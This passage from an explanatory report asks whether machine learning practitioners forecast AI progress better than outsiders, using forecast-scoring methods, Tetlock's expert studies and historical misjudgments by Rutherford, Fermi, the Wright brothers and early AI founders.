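# Do machine learning practitioners forecast AI progress better than outsiders?

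## Who is being compared and how forecasts are scored

AI forecasting means predicting what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, when they will do it, and how that will affect work and society. Governments and companies plan around such forecasts, and people who work on AI safety use them to choose which problems to take up first. Machine learning practitioners, who build programs that learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, may not be the best forecasters, even though they are the obvious people to ask. Knowing how to build something is a different skill from predicting when someone will build it, and other kinds of forecaster also have track records. A fair comparison has to specify who made each forecast and what would count as getting it right.

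### Practitioners, outsiders and the word "expert"

In this report, a practitioner is someone who builds or trains machine learning systems, or publishes research on doing so. Anyone else who forecasts AI progress is an outsider. Some outsiders are theorists, who forecast from a general model or argument about AI rather than from experience building it. A typical argument is that machines will match people once computers perform as many operations per second as a brain.

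Anyone, practitioner or not, can use trend extrapolation, which means fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) describes the method's best-known success in the field. In their 1995 textbook, the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of chess programs from 1965 onwards, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would pass the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

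Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The label comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers that won a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, between 2011 and 2015. *Asking Better Questions* (Dardaman and Gupta, 2023) describes superforecasters as the top 2% of the project's volunteers. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, most questions concerned geopolitical events more than a month but less than a year away, such as a deadly clash in the South China Sea. In a class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock said that superforecasters predicted events 400 days away about as accurately as ordinary participants predicted events 80 days away. He added that in earlier tournaments, with questions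 five years out, hardly anyone did better than simple extrapolation. Being a superforecaster is therefore good evidence of skill on questions about the next year, but rather weak evidence of skill on questions about 2040.

A domain expert is someone whom tournament or panel organisers recruit for knowledge of the subject. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), for instance, compared specialists in threats to humanity with superforecasters. A specialist in the threat from AI may never have trained a model, so domain experts and practitioners overlap only partly.

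The term "AI expert" is even looser. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 authors of papers at two machine learning conferences. Of the 352 who responded, 82% worked in academia and 21% in industry. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Grace, Stewart and colleagues, covered 2,778 authors from six publication venues. Both samples consist of practitioners, mostly academic ones. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) surveyed conference attendees, whether or not they had published there. Of its 164 complete responses, 45 came from a meeting on human-level AI, whose attendees presumably take the prospect more seriously than most. The "experts" in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* include AI scientists, industry leaders and policy researchers,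 so the panel's median combines forecasts from practitioners and outsiders.

None of these labels separates out the engineers at the frontier labs, the few companies that train the most capable models. Those engineers can see an unreleased system's results months before a professor reads about them. Company leaders see the same results, but they also raise money based on their predictions. Grouping engineers and leaders with conference authors hides most of the evidence on whether being close to the work improves forecasts.

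Mislabeling forecasters can invalidate a comparison of experts and non-experts, as it did in one influential paper. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 95 published predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) found that their spreadsheet had no column for expertise. They had used a column recording how each prediction was reached, in which "expert authority" meant roughly that the forecaster had relied on an expert's unexplained intuition, either their own or someone else's. As a result, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, were each counted as both an expert and a non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

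Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the forecaster's actual group. Among researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead. The share was 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among people who were neither researchers nor futurists, and half of that last group's predictions were more than 75 years out. The data are very sparse, but the groups do seem to differ in what they expect, so someone who counts only AGI researchers as experts will report a much nearer date than someone who counts only other AI researchers. The data can't show which group was right, since nearly all of the predicted dates were still in the future.

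### What the question asks for

Some forecasts about AI are much easier to check than others. The simplest kind predicts what score AI systems will reach by a given date on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test problems. Anyone can check it by looking up the score. However, scores cannot exceed 100%, so everyone's error shrinks as a benchmark nears saturation, the point at which scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish systems. A forecast about such a benchmark is a weak test of forecasting skill.

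Other questions ask when AI will reach some milestone, such as writing a publishable paper or doing every task that people do. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that most older forecasts were about machine intelligence in general, which has no agreed measure. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, reviewed old long-range forecasts and found that imprecise wording often made them hard to score.

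Question wording also affects the answers. In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), their term for unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The aggregate forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047. Other respondents were asked about machines that could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, which sounds nearly the same, but the 50% date was 2116. Within the HLMI question, people who named a year for a fixed probability put the 50% date 17 years away, while people who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. A practitioner whose forecast for a milestone like this is off by twenty years may have misjudged the technology, or may just have been asked a different version of the question.

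Forecasts of AI's effect on jobs or the economy have to account for adoption, which depends on factors such as prices, regulation, and hospitals' willingness to change how they work. The surveyors told respondents to consider feasibility instead, and defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could manage it within a year if it chose to. Practitioners have no obvious advantage in predicting adoption. Economic forecasts can also be hard to check. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite a famous projection that 47% of jobs were susceptible to automation in the coming decades, but a job can stay susceptible for a long time without anybody losing it.

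The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers one survey wave in which panelists forecast a benchmark result, the arrival of AGI and the overall effect of AI on society. Accuracy on the benchmark question does not prove skill on the other two.

### Scoring a probability

Suppose an engineer and an economist each estimate in January the chance that some AI system will pass a certain exam by December. The engineer says 10% and the economist says 30%. A system passes in October.

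The usual way to grade forecasts is the Brier score, (f − x)², where f is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The engineer gave a 10% chance that a system would pass, and the economist gave 30%. A system did pass, so the engineer scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and the economist scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. Both did worse than someone who knew nothing and said 50%, which would have scored 0.25. If no system had passed, the engineer would have scored 0.01 and the economist 0.09.

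We can't conclude much from one exam. Events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten, so the engineer's forecast may have been sensible. The score is more informative when averaged over many questions. If the two people repeated those forecasts on a hundred similar questions and 10 of the events occurred, the engineer's average would be 0.09 and the economist's 0.13. If 30 occurred, the averages would be 0.25 and 0.21, and the economist would score better. They would tie at 20. Statisticians call the Brier score "proper" because forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they really believe, not by exaggerating or hedging.

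The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. It is −ln(f) when the event happens and −ln(1 − f) when it does not, and lower is again better. The engineer gets 2.30 and the economist 1.20. Had the engineer said 1%, the Brier score would have been 0.98 and the logarithmic score 4.61. At 0.1%, the Brier score would barely change, at 0.998, but the logarithmic score would rise to 6.91. A forecaster who says 0% for something that then happens gets an infinite penalty, so their average stays infinite however well they do later. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by treating every 0 as 1%. The choice of rule matters for AI because anyone who had called an achievement all but impossible before it happened would be penalized far more under the logarithmic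 rule.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. To measure it, one gathers all the occasions on which a person said 10%, checks whether about a tenth of those events occurred, and does the same at every other level. Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, name weather forecasters and professional bridge players as among the best-calibrated groups that anyone has studied. But calibration can be cheap. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated and of no use to someone deciding about an umbrella. So statisticians split the Brier score into parts:

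Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − resolution

Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen, and it is largest when they happen half the time. Resolution measures how well the forecaster separates events that will happen from those that will not. If inside knowledge helps practitioners forecast, it should improve their resolution.

### Scoring a date, and what to beat

Many AI forecasts give a date instead of a probability. The date is usually a median, the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. In the researcher surveys, each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. To get a median for the group, Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points, average the curves, and find the year when the average reaches 50%. If that year is 2030 and the event happens in 2022,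 the forecast was eight years too late, or too pessimistic about AI progress. If 2030 passes and the event hasn't happened, the forecast was too early, but the size of the error is not yet known.

That asymmetry can make forecasters look biased when they are not. Suppose a group gave ten milestones a median date of 2035, and three have happened by 2026. Each of the three makes the group look nine years too slow, while the other seven are not counted because they are unresolved. A group with perfect judgment would show the same pattern, since some events must happen before their median date. A list of AI milestones that arrived "ahead of expert predictions" is therefore weak evidence of bias unless it also counts the milestones that could have arrived and did not. A better test would score all ten forecasts, using the probability the group gave to each event happening by 2026.

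A forecaster's error should also be compared with that of a simple baseline. The no-change baseline forecasts that tomorrow's value will equal today's. It is hard to beat when things change slowly, but usually too easy to beat on AI benchmarks, because scores keep rising. A baseline that extends the past trend is a fairer comparison there. Suppose the best score on a benchmark was 20% two years ago, 35% last year and 50% now. The no-change baseline predicts 50% for next year, and a straight-line trend predicts 65%. A practitioner predicts 60%, and the result is 80%. The practitioner's error of 20 points is smaller than the no-change baseline's (30 points) but larger than the trend baseline's (15 points). However, someone has to choose the trend's starting year and the shape of its curve, and a person who does so after seeing the result can pick whatever fits.

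### Why building the systems might help, and why it might not

Practitioners might forecast AI progress better than outsiders because they see results early and know what other people are trying. They also know which ideas failed for lack of computing power and which for deeper reasons. Grace and colleagues argue that familiarity with the technology and its past progress puts AI researchers in a good position to make educated guesses, but they concede that their respondents are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting".

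Working in the field also has less obvious drawbacks for forecasting. People who debug models all day repeatedly see them fail, and those failures may influence them more than a steady rise in average performance. This is conjecture, but it would push their forecasts later. Practitioners also tend to specialise. The median respondent in the 2023 survey had worked in their area of AI for five years, and knowing one corner of image recognition very well gives a person no special insight into progress in mathematics. Incentives can bias forecasts in either direction. A company founder who needs investors has a reason to name early dates, while a professor whose reputation rests on a rival approach has a reason to name late ones.

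Psychologists distinguish between the inside view and the outside view. Forecasters who take the inside view reason from the details of the case, such as the architecture, the bottleneck or the team, while those who take the outside view set these details aside and ask how similar cases turned out. Practitioners have detailed knowledge to use for the inside view, and superforecasters tend to start from the outside view. Tetlock's advice, which Dardaman and Gupta reproduce, is to balance the two. The outside view depends on choosing which cases count as similar. AI might be compared with computer chips, whose progress has been famously regular, or with past promises of thinking machines, and these comparisons give opposite forecasts.

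Armstrong and Sotala distinguish two kinds of progress, and their spreadsheet error does not affect this distinction. Some progress comes from "grind", meaning a lot of work and money, and some requires a new insight. People are fairly good at predicting grind, although project managers do it best when they are not directly involved in the project. Insight is much harder to predict. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers that was still open when they wrote. Mathematicians seldom tried to say when someone would prove it. Practitioners could be very good at predicting near-term progress from grind but no better than anyone else at predicting whether grind will be enough, a question that has divided the field for most of its history.

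### How well experts forecast in general

The largest body of evidence on expert forecasting comes from politics. Over almost twenty years, Tetlock asked specialists to predict events, and he published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. The project included 284 experts and about 29,000 predictions, according to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014). Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, explains that each person spread ten points over three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%.

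Gardner and Tetlock report that the average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a rule that always predicted more of the same, while formal statistical models beat everybody. Past the level of an attentive reader of good newspapers, further credentials added almost nothing to accuracy. Better forecasters differed from worse ones in their style of thinking. Tetlock called the worse group hedgehogs and the better group foxes. Hedgehogs applied one big idea everywhere and often called things certain or impossible, while foxes drew on many sources and often said "however". Applied to AI, this finding should worry theorists more than practitioners, since forecasting everything from one general argument is close to what a hedgehog does, though a practitioner with a favourite architecture can be a hedgehog too.

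Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, sums up the study's result as "While experts are bad, others are worse". Those others included undergraduates, who did far worse than the experts. The study does not show that experts are no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, though people often retell it that way. Collins also relays an objection from the economist Bryan Caplan that the questions were hard on experts. If a researcher leaves out the questions specialists find easy, the specialists' advantage over a newspaper reader will look small. The same worry applies to any AI forecasting contest whose organisers choose only questions on which informed people disagree.

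The 2024 study is more encouraging for specialists, and it bears more directly on the long horizons that matter for AI. Tetlock and colleagues went back to forecasts from 1988 and 1997, reaching up to 25 years ahead, about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and which borders would change. On nuclear weapons, the specialists did better, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057 for the non-specialists. Nearly all of the gap came from resolution, meaning that the specialists were better at distinguishing countries that would declare themselves nuclear powers, such as Pakistan, from those that would not, such as Sweden. On borders, the specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, which is no real difference. The researchers had expected specialists to exaggerate the risk of proliferation, because nuclear experts gain in importance when it looks likely, but the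 specialists overestimated it less than the others did. So an incentive to exaggerate need not show up in the forecasts, at least when the forecasters answer anonymously, as these did. The samples were tiny (four nuclear specialists in 1988 and eleven in 1997), so the result is best read as showing that specialist knowledge can improve forecasts made decades ahead in some subjects.

### Does AI research teach good judgment?

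Two psychologists, Kahneman, known for exposing experts' errors, and Klein, known for admiring their skill, expected to disagree about when a professional's intuition deserves trust. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they settled on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues about what comes next, and the person must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Fire commanders and neonatal nurses meet both conditions, but people who pick individual stocks do not, however experienced they are. Confidence is no guide to whether an intuition is sound, since an unskilled intuition feels the same as a skilled one to the person who has it.

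They add that experts are usually skilled at only some of the tasks in their field. An auditor may be excellent on accounts receivable and poor at spotting fraud. This becomes a problem when good feedback on accounts receivable makes the auditor confident about spotting fraud.

A machine learning practitioner who changes how a model trains finds out in hours or weeks whether the change worked, and does this hundreds of times. The conditions for good expert judgment therefore look at least partly met for predicting whether an experiment will work. Forecasting a field-wide benchmark a year ahead is a middling case, because the feedback is clear but comes once a year, and the benchmark may be saturated before anyone has had much practice. Forecasts of the date of human-level AI get no feedback, and a researcher with five years in the field has not yet been able to check a ten-year forecast of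 their own. Armstrong and Sotala compared the task of predicting human-level AI with a list of features that favour good expert performance, drawn partly from Kahneman and Klein, and the only one it clearly had was that people expect and tolerate errors.

Feedback on forecasts can be misleading as well as missing. Kahneman and Klein borrow the example of an early twentieth-century physician whose predictions of typhoid came true because he felt patients' tongues with unwashed hands and infected them. AI research may have a milder version of this problem, since a scientist who judges an approach hopeless stops working on it and so never collects the evidence that could prove the judgment wrong.

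There are two reasons not to judge practitioners by the conditions alone. First, the conditions concern intuition, and a practitioner who fits a curve to ten years of data is not relying on intuition. Grace and colleagues point out that long-run progress in several technologies, including computer hardware, has been impressively regular even though single breakthroughs were unpredictable, and that experts could use this regularity. An outsider with the same data could use it too. Second, the conditions can be applied too pessimistically. Kahneman and Klein took Tetlock's 2005 results to mean that long-term political forecasting is "simply impossible", but the nuclear forecasts later showed that some of it was possible.

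Practitioners are least equipped to forecast AI's economic effects. The relevant cues come from how firms and regulators behave, and training models gives no practice in reading them. A practitioner who has been right about the last three models may feel qualified to forecast unemployment, but by Kahneman and Klein's account, overconfidence is most likely in such cases.

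## Nuclear energy and powered flight: builders who misjudged their own field

Writers on AI forecasting often cite the histories of nuclear energy and powered flight. In each field, a leading expert dismissed an achievement that was only a few years away. The original records are less clear-cut than the usual retellings, and the details affect how much we can infer about AI practitioners.

### Rutherford's "moonshine"

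On September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus and ran the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge, spoke to the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Leicester. He said that hoping for power from turning one kind of atom into another was "talking moonshine", according to the next day's report in *The Times*, which the physics blog post *Advent calendar #23* (2011) reproduces. *Nature*'s report, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), gives the remark as "such expectations are the merest moonshine".

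Two other versions of Rutherford's remark differ on whether he was speaking only about the present or also predicting the future. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, quote him as limiting the claim to "the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". A 1939 biography has him saying of commercially useful atomic energy that "we are not likely ever to be able to do so". The limited claim was true, but the prediction was wrong, and the first reactor ran only nine years after the speech.

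Rutherford had good grounds for the narrower claim. In 1932 his colleagues John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts, but only about one proton in 100 million caused one. Even if each proton needed just 20,000 electronvolts, the machine would use two trillion for every 17 million it released, more than 100,000 times as much, and no one has ever gotten more energy out of that method than they put in.

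Rutherford also knew about the neutron, which his colleague James Chadwick had identified in 1932. A neutron has no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel it. But in 1933 he lacked a supply of neutrons that took little energy to produce. Badash and colleagues report that by January 1936 he was telling an audience that slow neutrons opened up "new possibilities" if someone could find such a supply.

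Rutherford may not have meant his "moonshine" remark as a forecast. The historian John Jenkin, whom *Advent calendar #23* quotes, argues that Rutherford deliberately played down atomic energy to delay a terrible weapon for as long as possible. Around 1930, Rutherford did tell a senior British defence official that nuclear research might one day matter to the country's defence. Badash and colleagues can't tell whether that was a real hunch or idle chatter. They attribute the "moonshine" remark to irritation with excited newspaper stories.

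Other scientists were divided. The Associated Press found three Americans who agreed with Rutherford and two who did not. One dissenter, Ernest Lawrence, built particle accelerators and called the problem "purely a matter of marksmanship". Frédéric Joliot-Curie predicted nuclear chain reactions at the 1935 Nobel ceremonies. Niels Bohr said in 1936 that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, "the remoter this goal seems to become". J. B. S. Haldane, a biochemist and so an outsider to nuclear physics, had guessed in 1924 that usable atomic energy would come after travel to the moon, but it came 27 years before. Quoting only Rutherford obscures the fact that a survey of nuclear physicists in 1935 would have found no consensus.

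### Szilard's chain reaction

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, read about the speech in a London newspaper. Szilard (1968) recalled in *Reminiscences* that he thought it over on a walk and, while crossing Southampton Row, realized that an element might exist whose nucleus splits when it absorbs one neutron and releases two. Those two could split two more nuclei, which would release four neutrons, and so on. After 80 doublings there would be about as many splits as there are atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. Each split would supply the projectiles for the next, so no energy would be needed to accelerate them, which would remove Rutherford's difficulty.

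Szilard was a physicist, but he had not yet worked on nuclei. He had recently read *The World Set Free*, a novel by H. G. Wells about a war fought with atomic bombs in 1956, though he took it as fiction at the time. He later told a friend that he "was thrown out of Rutherford's office" when he brought an early version of his chain reaction idea to the Cavendish.

Szilard did not know which element would work. The patent applications he began filing in March 1934 relied on beryllium, which looked promising only because the published mass of helium was wrong. They also mentioned uranium as an example of an unstable element. Few physicists were interested. In late December 1938 Szilard gave up and asked the British Admiralty, to which he had assigned the patent, to withdraw it. That same month Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, chemists in Berlin, found that bombarding uranium with neutrons produced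 barium, an element little more than half as heavy. The uranium had split. Szilard cancelled his request in January.

The person who foresaw the chain reaction gave up on the idea in the same month that others discovered nuclear fission, which made it workable. In a January 1939 letter quoted in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Nuclear Fission*, he doubted that nuclear power would be worth the investment, but saw that the discovery might lead to atomic bombs.

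### Fermi's ten per cent

Enrico Fermi, who had led the world's best-known neutron research group, had just moved from Rome to Columbia University when Szilard urged him, around February 1, 1939, to keep chain reaction research secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, an online retelling from the debate over AI risk, reports that another physicist, Isidor Rabi, pressed him to explain. Fermi said he thought a chain reaction was a "remote possibility", by which he meant a 10 per cent chance. The figure comes from Szilard's spoken recollections some twenty years later.

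When Fermi said this, physicists knew that splitting uranium released a great deal of energy, but no one had measured whether it released neutrons. Within weeks, in March, two experiments at Columbia and one in France found that about two neutrons came out for each one absorbed, according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history. The modern figure is about 2.5 per split. A chain reaction keeps going if at least one of those neutrons, on average, splits another nucleus, so a reactor can lose up to about 1.5 of them through its surface or to atoms that absorb them without splitting.

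A long engineering problem remained. The kind of uranium that slow neutrons split makes up only 0.7% of the natural metal. Fermi's team used graphite to slow the neutrons, obtained materials purer than any made before, and built dozens of experimental piles. On December 2, 1942, one of them sustained a chain reaction in Chicago.

Fermi's 10% was a poor forecast by the Brier score, since the event happened, but it was one offhand answer given before the most important measurement. Experts who had been wrong about uranium changed their minds quickly once they had data. In April, after the French result was published, the British physicist George Thomson, whom Szilard had failed to interest in chain reactions five years earlier, put the chance of a uranium power source at about even. When Robert Oppenheimer first heard that uranium could split, he offered a proof that it was impossible. He saw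 the experiment a few hours later and was soon talking about bombs.

Bohr's judgment is harder to score. In April 1939 he argued that an atomic bomb was out of the question because making one "would take the entire efforts of a country". He was roughly right about the effort required but wrongly assumed that no country would undertake it.

### The Wrights and Newcomb

In the summer of 1901, Wilbur and Orville Wright tested a new glider in North Carolina. *Not within a Thousand Years*, a web history of the tests, reports that the longest glide covered a record 389 feet, but that the wings produced much less lift than the brothers had calculated. They suspected an error in the published figures they had used. Wilbur later wrote that they considered the experiments a failure, and that he had predicted at the time that people would fly some day, but "it would not be within our lifetime".

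That is one of three versions of Wilbur's prediction. In a speech in Paris on November 5, 1908, reproduced in *Great Aviation Quotes*, Wilbur said he had told Orville in 1901 "that men would not fly for 50 years". Orville remembered the figure as a thousand years. The first two versions roughly agree, since Wilbur was 34 in 1901 and would have been 84 fifty years later. But all three are later recollections, and Wilbur was accepting a gold medal for flying when he gave the speech, so he had reason to make it a good story.

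The brothers flew on December 17, 1903. The longest of that day's four flights lasted 59 seconds, according to American Heritage's *How Wilbur Wright Taught Europe to Fly*. If Wilbur did say fifty years, he was 48 years too pessimistic. He made the forecast at the end of a bad season, and it was out of date within months because the brothers built a small wind tunnel that autumn and measured lift themselves.

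Outsiders did no better. Simon Newcomb, one of the best-known astronomers in America, published sceptical magazine articles in 1901 and in October 1903, the second about eight weeks before the flight. He argued mainly that doubling every dimension of a flying machine increases its wing area fourfold and its weight eightfold, so each square foot of wing has to carry twice the load. He concluded that a machine large enough for a person would probably need some new metal or new source of power, and suggested that people might never solve the problem of flight. His geometry is correct, but lift also increases with the square of speed, so the larger machine can carry the doubled load by flying about 1.4 times as fast. Newcomb was a theorist in this report's sense, and his error was worse than Wilbur's, because Wilbur expected someone to fly eventually.

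Most journalists missed the first powered flight even after it had happened. Kelly (1955), in *They Wouldn't Believe*, argues that the press ignored the Wright brothers for years because it could not believe that anyone had flown, and later excused itself by calling them secretive.

### The "no fire alarm" argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, brought these stories into the AI debate in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). The essay starts with a 1968 psychology experiment in which a waiting room filled with smoke. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks people hold back for fear of looking foolish, and that a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially safe to leave. He argues that nothing will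 do this for AGI, because people will be able to dispute every warning sign until the end.

The history supports one step of this argument. Yudkowsky writes that major technologies "very often" still seem decades away five years before they arrive, even to the scientists closest to them. He cites Wilbur Wright's estimate that flight was fifty years away, Fermi's 10% estimate for a chain reaction (which Yudkowsky gives as 90% confidence that it was impossible) and Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power as "moonshine". He adds that Fermi later put net power from fission fifty years off, but admits he has lost the citation, so the claim deserves no weight.

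He argues that "decades away" usually means "I don't see how to do it", which feels the same whether the answer is two years off or fifty. Experts also judge difficulty by the tools they have now. Rutherford's colleagues had to split atoms a few at a time with an accelerator, and AI researchers spend long nights trying to get a model to train, so the goal feels remote in both cases.

Yudkowsky also describes asking a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One said that systems would not reach 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. A few months later a new method reached up to 70%, and Yudkowsky suggested that the forecaster might be getting nervous. The forecast held, as the best systems were still at around 70% in early 2019,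 but a three-year version would have been wrong, because they reached about 90% before the end of that year.

None of this suggests that outsiders forecast better than practitioners. Yudkowsky criticises confidence about dates in anyone. He argues that progress depends on what the best-informed people know, so people further from the work will be even more surprised by it.

### Why the stories can't give a rate

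Yudkowsky concedes that people also said "fifty years" when the technology really was fifty years away. The value of an expert's "not soon" depends on how often experts say it when a technology is close compared with when it is far away. Suppose they say it 95% of the time when the technology is far away. If they also say it 95% of the time when the technology is close, the statement carries no information, which is roughly Yudkowsky's view. If they say it 50% of the time when the technology is close, hearing it should cut the odds that the technology is close by almost half. If they say it only 10% of the time, it should cut those odds to about a tenth of their previous value.

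The cases of Rutherford, Fermi and Wilbur Wright are compatible with all three. They show that a leading insider can be badly wrong shortly before success, so an insider's "not soon" can't settle the matter. They don't show how often this happens, because people remember pessimistic forecasts that were wrong and forget the ones that were right, as they would if an engineer had said in 1901 that a moon landing was a long way off.

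The stories also come only from technologies that arrived. They have the same flaw as a list of AI milestones that beat their predicted dates, because they leave out overly optimistic forecasts about technologies that still haven't arrived.

Fusion, the joining of light nuclei that powers the sun, is the best-known of those fields. In August 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva, predicted that people would learn to release fusion energy in a controlled way within two decades. By 1975 no reactor had produced more energy than it consumed. In 1976 US government planners drew up schedules for different levels of funding. The fastest had a demonstration power plant running around 1990, and the slowest never reached one. In 1980 Congress passed a law that aimed for a plant by about 2000, but there was none by then either. Defenders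 of the field rightly point out that the faster schedules were never funded, but a forecast of when a technology will arrive has to account for funding. Developers of driverless cars later made similar mistakes. Fusion is also famous for its missed dates, so it can't be used to estimate how often builders misjudge their own field either.

In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright assessed all 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in 1967. Judges at the end of the century rated about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications as correct, compared with fewer than half in other fields. Albright attributed the difference to steady trends in the cost and power of computing. Kahn and Wiener did not build computers, so outsiders could forecast that field well when it had a regular trend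 to follow. The study had no comparable list from engineers, so it can't show whether builders would have done better.

Gordon Moore, who identified the trend, was himself a builder. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recount that while working at the chip maker Fairchild in the 1960s, he tracked several measures of progress, including cost per transistor and logic speed, and after some years saw that the number of transistors on a chip was following a neat curve. This became Moore's law, probably the most successful long-range forecast any engineer has made about their own field. The forecast held partly because the semiconductor industry later adopted the curve as its official roadmap and worked to stay on it.

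## AI researchers and their critics from 1957 to AlphaGo

The founders of AI research set deadlines for several of their forecasts, and those deadlines passed long ago, so the forecasts can now be checked. Few of the founders were machine learning practitioners in the modern sense, because most wrote programs that followed hand-written rules, but they were the nearest equivalent at the time. Two of their best-known critics, a philosopher and a mathematician, also made claims specific enough to check.

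### Ten-year predictions from 1957

Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958) is the published version of a talk Herbert Simon gave to operations researchers in Pittsburgh on November 14, 1957. It predicted that within ten years a digital computer would become world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. It also predicted that, in the same period, a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements about such programs. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints all four predictions.

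Simon and Allen Newell built AI programs themselves. Their Logic Theorist had proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a classic work on logic, according to Dreyfus's *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a hostile account of the field. Simon also mentioned a computer that designed small electric motors, one that played "a pretty fair game of checkers" and one that composed music using the rules of Renaissance counterpoint, but he warned that successful programs of this kind were "still very few".

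None of the four predictions had clearly come true by November 1967. A computer beat the world chess champion in a match in 1997, 30 years late. The theorem prediction is harder to date. In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s that had defeated several good mathematicians. If that counts, the prediction came true 29 years late, but people had already stated the conjecture, so the program proved it without discovering it. The music prediction had no agreed test. In psychology, many researchers did start to describe the mind as an information processor, but most of their theories never became programs.

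Simon's other famous forecast was that "within twenty years" machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Writers often date it to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book, but Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down many original sources for Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. The twenty years therefore ended in 1980, and the forecast was badly wrong.

The passage around the quotation is more careful. Simon expected people to keep plenty of jobs even if machines could do everything, because employers would use machines where their advantage over people was largest and leave people the rest. He thought people would still do manual work in rough surroundings, some unstructured problem solving and face-to-face service. That list has proved much more accurate than the date, since computers took over payroll work long before robots could do plumbing.

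Marvin Minsky, another founder, was vaguer. In 1961 he said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime. They had not when he died in 2016, but the forecast is hard to score because he said only "may". In 1967 he wrote more boldly that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, he was wrong by 1997 at the latest.

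Minsky's most quoted forecast probably shouldn't count. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and Muehlhauser gives good reasons to believe him. The reporter called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described a Stanford robot as fit to explore the moon by itself for months, though it could barely get down a straight corridor.

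Theorists were over-optimistic too. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress by 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, give or take ten years. So builders overrating their own programs can't explain these early errors.

### Why well-informed people got it wrong

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, looked for the founders' mistake in the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name. The proposers thought ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves. They included Minsky, John McCarthy and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and knew as much about computers as anyone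 alive. They broke the problem into parts and pointed to earlier successes. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the proposal would have looked like the most reliable forecast available.

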